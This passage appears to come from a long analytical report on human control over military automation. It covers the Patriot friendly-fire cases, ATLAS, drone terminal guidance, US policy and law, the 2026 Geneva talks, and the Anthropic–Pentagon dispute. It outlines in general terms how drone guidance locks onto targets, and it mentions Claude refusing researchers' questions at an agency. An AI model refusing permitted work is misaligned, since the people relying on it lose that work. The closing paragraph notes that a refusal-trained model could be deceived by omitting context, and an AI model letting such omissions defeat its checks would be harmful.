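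In Hawley's version, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The officer directing the batteries from battalion level wanted to prepare for an attack and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first ready launcher would fire. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the interceptor hit the Hornet, which was nearby.

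The two accounts differ on whether anybody decided to launch. Both could be accurate on this point if investigators treated the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire, which it effectively was. In Central Command's account, several reports matched but were all wrong. Two radars of the same type can make the same mistake, as can two analysts who read the same database entry.

Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the officer had done what the Army trained him to do. Central Command announced in 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

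The standby rule gave people less control than it appeared to. It moved the human decision from "fire at this track" to "make the launchers ready", and it did not ensure that the person giving the order knew that the two now had the same effect. The officer also had no new information about the track on which to base a second look.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success (Defense Science Board, 2005). Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

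Those figures repeat the difficulty of finding rare military vehicles in civilian traffic. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds like excellent accuracy. But American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those were against friendly aircraft, which is 18 per cent. (The true error rate per aircraft is unknown, because many sorties never came near a battery, while others may have passed several.)

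The task force thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. In a third incident, an American pilot made the error, firing on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

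Giving operators more control works only if they can use it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let operators' skills in tracking other aircraft fade. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley thinks that people are very poor at supervising automation and that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army has since changed its training to include cases like those of 2003, but he found it still too short, and crews still made similar errors in tests that departed from the script.

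Ding puts more weight on development, arguing that the Pentagon leaves software largely to contractors and consults soldiers only at the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. The Tornado case partly supports him, because the broad missile profile was a design decision that the crew could not correct in a minute. But the missing codes and radio equipment were failures of preparation for war, which better software development would not have fixed.

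The Air Force responded to the second shooting by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That prevented another mistaken launch, but Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because crews might not have had time to ask permission. He does not oppose automatic fire, because he thinks a crew that insists on approving each shot will be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once.

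### A gun that aims for its crew

Changing a setting switches Patriot between decision support and autonomous operation. Much of the argument over the US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), an aiming aid for armoured vehicle crews, was about wording.

In February 2019 the Army invited companies to propose technology for its Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), which was meant to let vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. The news site Quartz reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines. The Army then revised its request to state that the work remained subject to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons and that the request did not change that policy. The revision did not alter the description of the system itself.

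Army engineers presented ATLAS as a helper for the gunner. Software searches the images from the vehicle's cameras, marks possible targets and points the gun at one of them. The gunner looks at that target and decides whether to fire.

Soldiers and critics disagree about what "engage" means. For a soldier, it can cover everything from turning the gun to pulling the trigger, so a tool that speeds up the turning helps to engage a target. For a critic, it means firing, so software that engages targets is an autonomous weapon. Both descriptions fit the same division of work under the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues. Software gathers and analyses the images and does most of the physical work of aiming, and the gunner chooses among the targets it has found.

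The Army's description is fair as long as the gunner controls the trigger, but the word "support" understates the system's influence. When the computer has already pointed the gun at a vehicle, the gunner sees that vehicle in the sight and nothing to either side of it. Pointing the gun is the strongest form of cueing, and it may cause the tunnelling that Yeh and Wickens found with much weaker cues. The gunner's decision to fire is also easy to remove, because the computer that points the gun would need only a connection to the firing circuit.

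### Drones that keep going when the signal stops

With the small attack drones used in the war in Ukraine, a person usually aims and terminal guidance software completes the attack, whereas with ATLAS, software aims and a person fires.

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. The picture and the pilot's commands travel by radio. The signal weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings, and jammers near the target weaken it further, so pilots often lose control in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance takes over there, in roughly these steps:

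1. The pilot flies towards a target, for example a truck, and looks at it on the screen.
2. The pilot marks the truck, and the software draws a box around it.
3. The software finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre.
4. The radio link fails, and the drone flies on until it hits.

The simplest weapons that finish an attack themselves follow only a pattern of light and dark, and do not need a label such as "truck". The person who marked the pattern judged that it was a lawful target. More advanced versions also recognize types of object, which helps them keep tracking a vehicle when its appearance changes as it turns.

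The pilot's judgement can go out of date during the drone's final approach. A drone flying at 25 metres a second needs 20 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 220 metres, perhaps from an open road to the yard of a house. The pilot can break off the attack only if the video link still works. A gunner's judgement can also go out of date while a shell is in flight, but the shell lands where the gunner aimed, whereas the drone follows the truck into the yard.

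A lock can also slip to a similar truck that passes, as it can in the tracking software that video analysts use. Software that stops tracking when the pattern disappears will probably waste the drone. If it searches for the nearest match instead, it may attack a vehicle that the pilot never marked. Engineers call this search reacquisition, and it can turn a weapon that follows a person's choice of target into one that selects its own. Similarly, the seeker on the interceptor that hit the Hornet found an aircraft instead of the missile that the radar had reported.

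### How much terminal guidance helps

Supporters of terminal guidance say that it greatly raises hit rates, but estimates of the rate without it vary. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Reuters in 2024 that most FPV units hit with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. He predicted about 80 per cent with AI. In a 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar estimated that terminal guidance raises the rate from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, writing for RUSI the same year, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so at most 20 to 40 per cent hit.

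If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance.

| Source | Hit rate without terminal guidance | Hit rate with it | Drones per hit, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk | 30–50% | about 80% (predicted) | 2 to 3.3, then 1.3 |
| Bondar | 10–20% | 70–80% | 5 to 10, then about 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Watling and Reynolds | at most 20–40% | no figure | at least 2.5 to 5 |

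The sources that give a figure put a guided drone's hit rate at about three in four. That would be about a fivefold improvement on Bondar's figures and a twofold improvement on Makarchuk's. None of these numbers comes from a controlled trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. Commanders may also give the best equipment to their best pilots, which would make the software look better than it is. The software still very likely improves the hit rate, because losing the signal is a common cause of failure and the software addresses it directly.

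A hit rate measures how often a drone strikes the object the pilot marked. If the pilot marks an ambulance by mistake, better guidance makes the drone more likely to destroy it. Terminal guidance could spare people nearby by reducing the number of stray drones, but it does not improve the choice of target.

Based on the available figures, terminal guidance appears to have been established but far from universal by the start of 2026. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion received a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so this order would equip fewer than one in a hundred. Other companies sell similar modules, so the true share is higher, but probably still a minority. Russia also uses automatic target tracking, including on its Lancet attack drone.

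Both armies also overcome jamming without autonomy by flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The pilot sees the target through the fibre and steers until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it does not suit every mission. Jamming is one of the main military arguments for autonomy, but these drones show that overcoming it does not always require taking the last decision away from the pilot.

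### Following a target or finding one

To use a drone that finds its own target, a person launches it towards an area without marking a target first. The drone's software searches the camera's images for anything that matches its target profile, such as a tank, and the drone attacks the match without anyone having looked at that particular target.

Both Ukraine and Russia have been linked to such weapons. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Both reports come from sources with a motive to exaggerate, a manufacturer and a wartime enemy, so they are better evidence of what engineers can build than of how often armies use it.

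Outsiders have great difficulty checking whether a pilot or the drone chose the target. A drone that follows a target marked by its pilot can have the same camera, processor and explosive as one that searches for targets itself. Video of the final dive would also look the same, and only a record of the moment before it would show whether a pilot had marked the target.

### One person and many weapons

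Terminal guidance frees a pilot from steering during the final approach, which makes it tempting to give each pilot several drones. Suppose that the drones ask permission before they attack, and that one supervisor answers. The number of requests that he can handle is

requests = time window ÷ time per decision

A supervisor who needs 10 seconds for each decision can handle at most three requests during a 30-second chance to attack. If requests arrive at random, at an average of two every 30 seconds, the supervisor is busy only two thirds of the time, but four or more will still arrive in about one 30-second window in seven.

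The system's designers have to decide whether the weapons fire or hold when a request goes unanswered. For example, a supervisor might receive 12 simultaneous requests, 8 for real targets and 4 mistaken, and examine only 3 of them, correctly approving 2 real targets and rejecting 1 mistake.

| | Real targets attacked | Mistakes attacked | Real targets left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means "fire" | 8 | 3 | 0 |
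| Silence means "hold" | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Four supervisors, every request examined | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the supervisor prevents one of four wrongful attacks, although it would be accurate to report that a person was supervising every weapon. The second row keeps the decision with a person but loses most of the weapons' military value, and the third needs three more people.

The right default depends on how much harm a missed target would do. If the 12 objects are ballistic missiles falling on a city, holding fire lets six real missiles through. If they are trucks on a road, six trucks get away, and there may be another chance to hit them tomorrow. This is a good reason to accept automatic fire against missiles, but a much weaker reason to extend it to vehicles or people.

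The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Citing research that includes a laboratory study of automated driving, it argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps up to about seven seconds. At five seconds per decision, the supervisor could handle six requests in the window instead of three, but with less thought about each. The group reasonably calls its figure a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee.

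But the rule might do little in the cases that inspired it. The proposal excludes defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, so a Patriot battery facing ballistic missiles would probably be exempt. The group says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry, which is the better source, puts it at about a minute. That is twelve times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired on a friendly aircraft.

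### Three questions to ask of a weapon

Names such as "support", "semi-autonomous" and "supervised" do not reliably show who controls an attack, and legal definitions use them in different ways. The answers to three practical questions are more informative:

- Who chose this particular target?
- What can change after that choice?
- What happens if the operator does nothing?

| System | Who chose this target | What can change afterwards | If the operator does nothing |
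|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The crew, relying on the software's label | The missile may home in on something else, but the crew can abort it | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Software, by matching a profile | The same | It launches |
| ATLAS, as the Army describes it | The gunner, among targets the software found | Little, since a shell arrives within seconds | The gun does not fire |
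| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | The target moves, people approach it or the lock slips | Before the lock, no attack; after it, the drone strikes |
| Searching drone | Software, by matching a profile | Anyone may enter the area after launch | It attacks what it finds |

Even when a pilot chooses the target, weapons differ in how much of the attack the pilot decides. A pilot who marks a parked tank two seconds before impact has made nearly the whole decision. If he marks a moving truck from several kilometres away and then loses the video feed, he has chosen the truck but not where the weapon will hit it or who will be nearby. The longer the gap between marking and impact, the more is left to the software, and at some point "the pilot chose it" no longer describes the attack well.

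The answer to the third question can change during an attack, so it has to be given for each moment. On the evening the Hornet was shot down, doing nothing was safe while the launchers were on standby but not once they were ready, and on Hawley's account the officer who ordered the change did not realize this. A crew's display should show the current answer.

A software update can also change which decisions a weapon makes itself, without any visible change to the weapon. A drone that tracks a target the pilot has marked could be allowed to reacquire a lost target after one update and to search for its own after another. Anyone who approved the weapon would have to learn of each update and examine the weapon again.

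## Laws, policies and contracts that draw the line

American officials use Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, to decide whether a weapon with new software needs another review. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Because it is the department's own policy, a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does.

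### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do

The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer the weapon onto its target at the end of its flight. The category also includes missiles that start searching for their target only after launch, if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected.

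Where the directive draws the line depends almost entirely on the word "select", which the 2012 edition defined as determining that a particular target or group of targets is to be engaged. By that definition, a gunner who fires at the truck that ATLAS has already put in his sights has selected it. The word "group" is also vague. An operator who picks out six tanks on a road has clearly selected a group, but the directive sets no limit on how large a group can be before it becomes a type of target, such as "tanks in this district".

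A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Not required, because the directive exempts this kind of defence |
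| Drone that searches for its own targets | Autonomous | Required twice |

Designers of both kinds of weapon must also allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous* quotes. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said "appropriate" is a flexible term and the right level varies between weapons and situations. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing an area, a time and a type of target hours before the weapon finds a target.

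The directive requires three senior officials to approve a drone that finds a truck by itself. It does not require this approval for software such as the Maven Smart System, even if it lists a thousand trucks for an officer to confirm, because the software is not a weapon. Other Pentagon policies apply to such software, including the five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020, but they do not require the same senior approval.

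### A doctrine that looks past the loop

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that a new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the document does not supply.

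A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The reply could be true of present practice, since the doctrine describes the future. But doctrine shapes training and purchases, so the chapter is some evidence of what the armed forces expect to buy.

In early June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine reprint of a Bloomberg story. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. That seems safer than starting afresh, because an official writing new definitions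 could exempt a weapon from review by redefining "select".

### What Congress has tried

A law would be harder to change than a directive. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. The bill would ban the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*.

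The bill would replace "appropriate levels" of judgment with a person's authorization, a much firmer rule. Its effect would depend on what a person has to authorize. If an officer had to approve each target, Patriot batteries could not fire automatically at anything with people inside. If approving the weapon's activation were enough, the bill would change little. The bill would also barely affect decision support, because an officer who approves a target nomination after three seconds has still authorized it.

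Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence authorization bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*) welcome such steps but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

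A bill approved in committee does not bind the Pentagon until the full Senate and the House agree on one text and the president signs it. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust guardrails in the act for fiscal year 2027.

### Distinction, precaution and proportionality

International humanitarian law governs every attack, whether or not software is involved. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main duties. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but most of these duties also bind them as customary law, which develops from the settled practice of states.

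| Duty | What the attacker must do | What software can contribute | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives | Sort sensor data and point out signs of civilian use | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Precaution | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change | Compare images, search records, suggest a smaller bomb | When to stop checking |
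| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Estimate the blast and the number of people nearby | Whether the advantage justifies the deaths |

Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. The same presumption covers buildings that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, but the rule applies to each person separately, so a list's average accuracy cannot satisfy it. In the invented example where the score's cut-off was loosened, only three in ten of the added names belonged to members of the armed group. If the only evidence against a man is that the looser cut-off put him on the list, he is more likely than not a civilian, and an attack on him would be very hard to defend.

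"Feasible" means what is practically possible at the time, so better tools can raise the standard. A staff of 20 in 2003 could not have compared every building on its list with a recent photograph. If software can now do that in minutes, a commander who has it but doesn't use it has a weaker excuse for bombing a school. Decision support could help armies obey the law, as its advocates argue, but only if staffs use it to check targets as well as to find them.

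Whether an attack is proportionate depends partly on the military advantage of that particular attack. Officers have described a fixed allowance in Gaza of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, which the IDF denies. Such an allowance cannot replace a judgement about each attack, because the advantage of killing one fighter differs from that of killing another.

Decision support and autonomous weapons make these duties harder to meet at different moments. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it, and the assessment may be out of date when the weapon strikes. A person using decision support assesses the attack at the time but may rely too heavily on the software's output. States broadly agree that people may use automated tools to help meet their obligations, that this use has some limit, and that people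 must be able to foresee and control a weapon's effects to a reasonable degree.

Legal responsibility stays with people in either case, though it may be hard to identify who is responsible. Blanchard and Bruun describe the "problem of many hands", in which designers, data staff and users all shape a result through choices made at different times. In the Minab case, an old database entry, an unread remark and a rushed list all contributed, and perhaps no single person did anything a court would call a crime.

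### Does a target list need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers check, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military objective. Only a minority of states are known to conduct these reviews regularly. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

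An autonomous weapon clearly needs a legal review. Blanchard and Bruun consider it unsettled whether decision support needs one, because it informs an attack without carrying it out. The ICRC has argued that the software should be reviewed if it is built into a weapon platform, which makes it part of a means of warfare, or if it influences how forces use their weapons, which makes it a method of warfare.

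Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the reported Israeli systems and argue that such software goes beyond assistance. They find that it increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. If they are right, a state that reviews the bomb but not the targeting software leaves out the part of the process where many of the errors arise.

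One can argue the opposite from the ordinary meaning of the words, because a database, unlike a weapon, does not harm people. Armies have always used maps, informers and card indexes to find targets without sending them to weapons lawyers. The ICRC's second category is also so wide that it would include weather forecasts, which influence how pilots use their bombs. A general tool would probably pass review anyway, because lawyers would find some lawful use for it, and the approval would then reveal little about its actual use.

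There is a good argument that reviewing all decision-support software would be too broad, but it supports narrowing the test more than dropping review. A state could review software that names or ranks people and objects for attack, or proposes a weapon to use against them, and leave out forecasts and spare-parts lists. Under that test, lawyers would have asked what cut-off Lavender used, how many names at that cut-off were wrong, and what evidence an analyst would see.

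A review done only when a system is adopted would soon be out of date. Officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which changed the error rate without changing the program. A useful review would have to specify a range of permitted settings and require a new review before anyone goes outside it. Even then, each state reviews its own systems, usually in secret, and no outside body checks the result.

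### What the Red Cross recommends

The ICRC accepts that commanders must consider all available information and that decision-support software may help them do so. It advises particular caution with tools that predict or recommend, and holds that relying on a single output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law.

The ICRC recommends that users be able to compare a system's output with another source, and to understand and challenge it, which means knowing the system's limits in the circumstances at hand. It also wants systems and procedures designed to preserve enough time for deliberation. In support, it cites US Army guidance on "tactical patience", the practice of slowing down to avoid killing civilians.

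The ICRC also worries about programs that combine steps several people used to take, because the officer may be left to decide only whether to trust the software. Automation bias can then turn the officer's approval into what the ICRC calls a rubber stamp.

These recommendations fit the evidence from the experiments and from Minab, where an independent source would have shown the school. But the ICRC sets no minimum time and no test for whether a user can really challenge an output, so an army could accept every recommendation without changing anything. The standard may be impossible to meet for some tools. An analyst who has only phone records can do little to challenge a score computed from them, so the ICRC's principles would count against using such a tool to nominate people at all.

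### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and has 128 parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The last good opportunity to meet that deadline was the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, a five-day meeting in Geneva that ended early on 21 November.

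Before the UN talks, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. An Associated Press story carried by WFTV reports that the effort fell short and that activists blamed Russia and the United States. Advocacy groups said the obstruction came largely from Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as those two countries. Parties to the convention decide by consensus, so there was no vote to show who opposed what.

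States agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others.

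After years of discussion, the experts now have a deadline for producing a text, but any single party can still block the result in 2028, as it could this year. In October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. If the experts fail, those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

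### Three ways to handle decision support

The new mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so a resulting instrument could place no limits on headquarters software. Decision support comes up more in broader discussions of military AI, such as a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 and the international summits on responsible military AI, but neither produces binding rules.

In a report for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun offer governments three options: include decision support in the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will.

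Covering decision support in a treaty on autonomous weapons would suit the many systems that can work with or without human approval, and would stop an army from escaping the rules by adding an officer who approves everything. But it would make a difficult negotiation harder. States that already disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon would also have to agree on which intelligence software counts, and opponents of any treaty would welcome the delay.

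A separate process for decision support could cover issues that hardly arise with autonomous weapons, such as the quality of databases and the number of cases per reviewer. It would probably take years to begin, and armies would have to describe some of their most secret work. Without specific rules, the general law remains in force, which has some value because UN investigators could apply it to Minab without a treaty on software. But investigators arrive after people have died, and the general law does not set out how a military staff should design a review.

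After Geneva, adding decision support to the current talks looks like the least promising option. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, apply lessons from the weapons talks on oversight and accountability, and commission research on what they do not yet know. A few willing armies could make a modest start by agreeing on what to record about each approval.

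### Claude and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also draw a line by refusing to sell their software for certain uses. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried this in 2026.

Anthropic did accept military work. It says it was the first AI company to put its most capable models on classified government networks, according to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Defence and security agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that Claude was also used inside Maven.

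The Pentagon sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic asked for two exceptions. It would not allow fully autonomous weapons, because it thought today's models were not reliable enough and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also refused mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights. The objection to autonomous weapons is about current reliability, so it could lapse as models improve.

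By its own account, Anthropic's position was close to accepting decision support but nothing beyond it. The Pentagon describes the restrictions as much broader. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms of service ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of the coverage. Battle management is decision support, so his account conflicts with Anthropic's. Michael may have meant the company's general terms, while Anthropic was describing what it had offered in negotiations. Claude's work inside Maven suggests that, in practice, the company did not prevent such use.

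On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. That label, normally applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, also lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work. The air campaign against Iran began the next day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude to support it, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

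Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

| Law | Court | Result | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal district court in San Francisco | August 2026, for Anthropic | The law requires a bad motive, which Anthropic lacked, and the government was retaliating for its public statements |
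| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one | The law does not require a bad motive, and the Pentagon's fear was reasonable |

The Pentagon's best argument to the appeals court was that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of a mission. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms.

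The evidence for the danger was weaker than the argument for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as almost any software maker could. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour, so they did not find that Claude would have failed in battle.

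Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Seventeen former national security officials, in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, argue that the Pentagon announced its decision first and found the reasons afterwards. The dates support them on the order of events, since Hegseth's announcement came four days before the formal determination. That order does not prove that the concern about reliability was false, but a determination made after the decision is poor evidence for the concern.

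Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report in Adevărul that relays Reuters and Al Jazeera. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, which no court has confirmed. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed similar rulings before (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

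At the start of December 2026, Anthropic has won against one designation, but the other still excludes it. The Pentagon planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said in November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities".

### What other suppliers agreed to

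By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. The terms that are public differ less from Anthropic's than one might expect given the dispute.

| Supplier | Stated limits | Position with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models, no mass domestic surveillance | Excluded |
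| OpenAI | No directing of autonomous weapons, no mass domestic surveillance, no high-stakes automated decisions | Working under contract |
| Google | Left Project Maven in 2018, but dropped its general pledge against AI for weapons in 2025 | Working on classified systems |
| Palantir | Says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that users choose and approve targets | Runs the Maven Smart System |

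OpenAI published its limits in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They cover both of Anthropic's exceptions and add a third. If such limits made a company a danger to the supply chain, OpenAI should be one too. The different treatment fits the finding of retaliation, but it also fits a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI's contract gives the company less say over when someone has broken it. OpenAI says its role is to help inform decisions about military AI, not to make them alone.

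The reach of terms like OpenAI's depends largely on the word "direct". A model that picks a truck and sends a drone at it directs the weapon, but one that ranks forty trucks for an officer who approves the top ten in a minute probably does not. Such terms would therefore probably permit most of the practices that worry critics of decision support.

Companies that want stricter terms have little protection. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to bar federal agencies from retaliating against firms that limit how customers use their products, but it failed along party lines in March, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). The former officials warn that no company can keep a safety promise if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

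### What a supplier can verify

Suppose a program sends a language model on a classified network forty vehicle descriptions and a request to rank the vehicles by military importance. The program may show the ranking to an analyst or pass the first entry to a drone. The request can look identical in both cases, so neither the model nor its maker can use it to determine whether the model is providing decision support or is part of an autonomous weapon.

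The company is also unlikely to see the request, because armed forces run such models on closed networks. A firm that cannot alter a deployed model usually cannot see how it is used either. A supplier could hardly check which strikes relied on its model when the US military says it cannot tell.

Anthropic or OpenAI could train a model to refuse requests that seem to come from an autonomous weapon. The model would have to guess from the wording, so it would sometimes refuse a legitimate request from a headquarters under attack, and an engineer could deceive it by leaving out any mention of the drone. Refusals were also part of the evidence against Anthropic in court. A supplier that can better enforce its terms during an operation also gives commanders more reason to fear depending on it.

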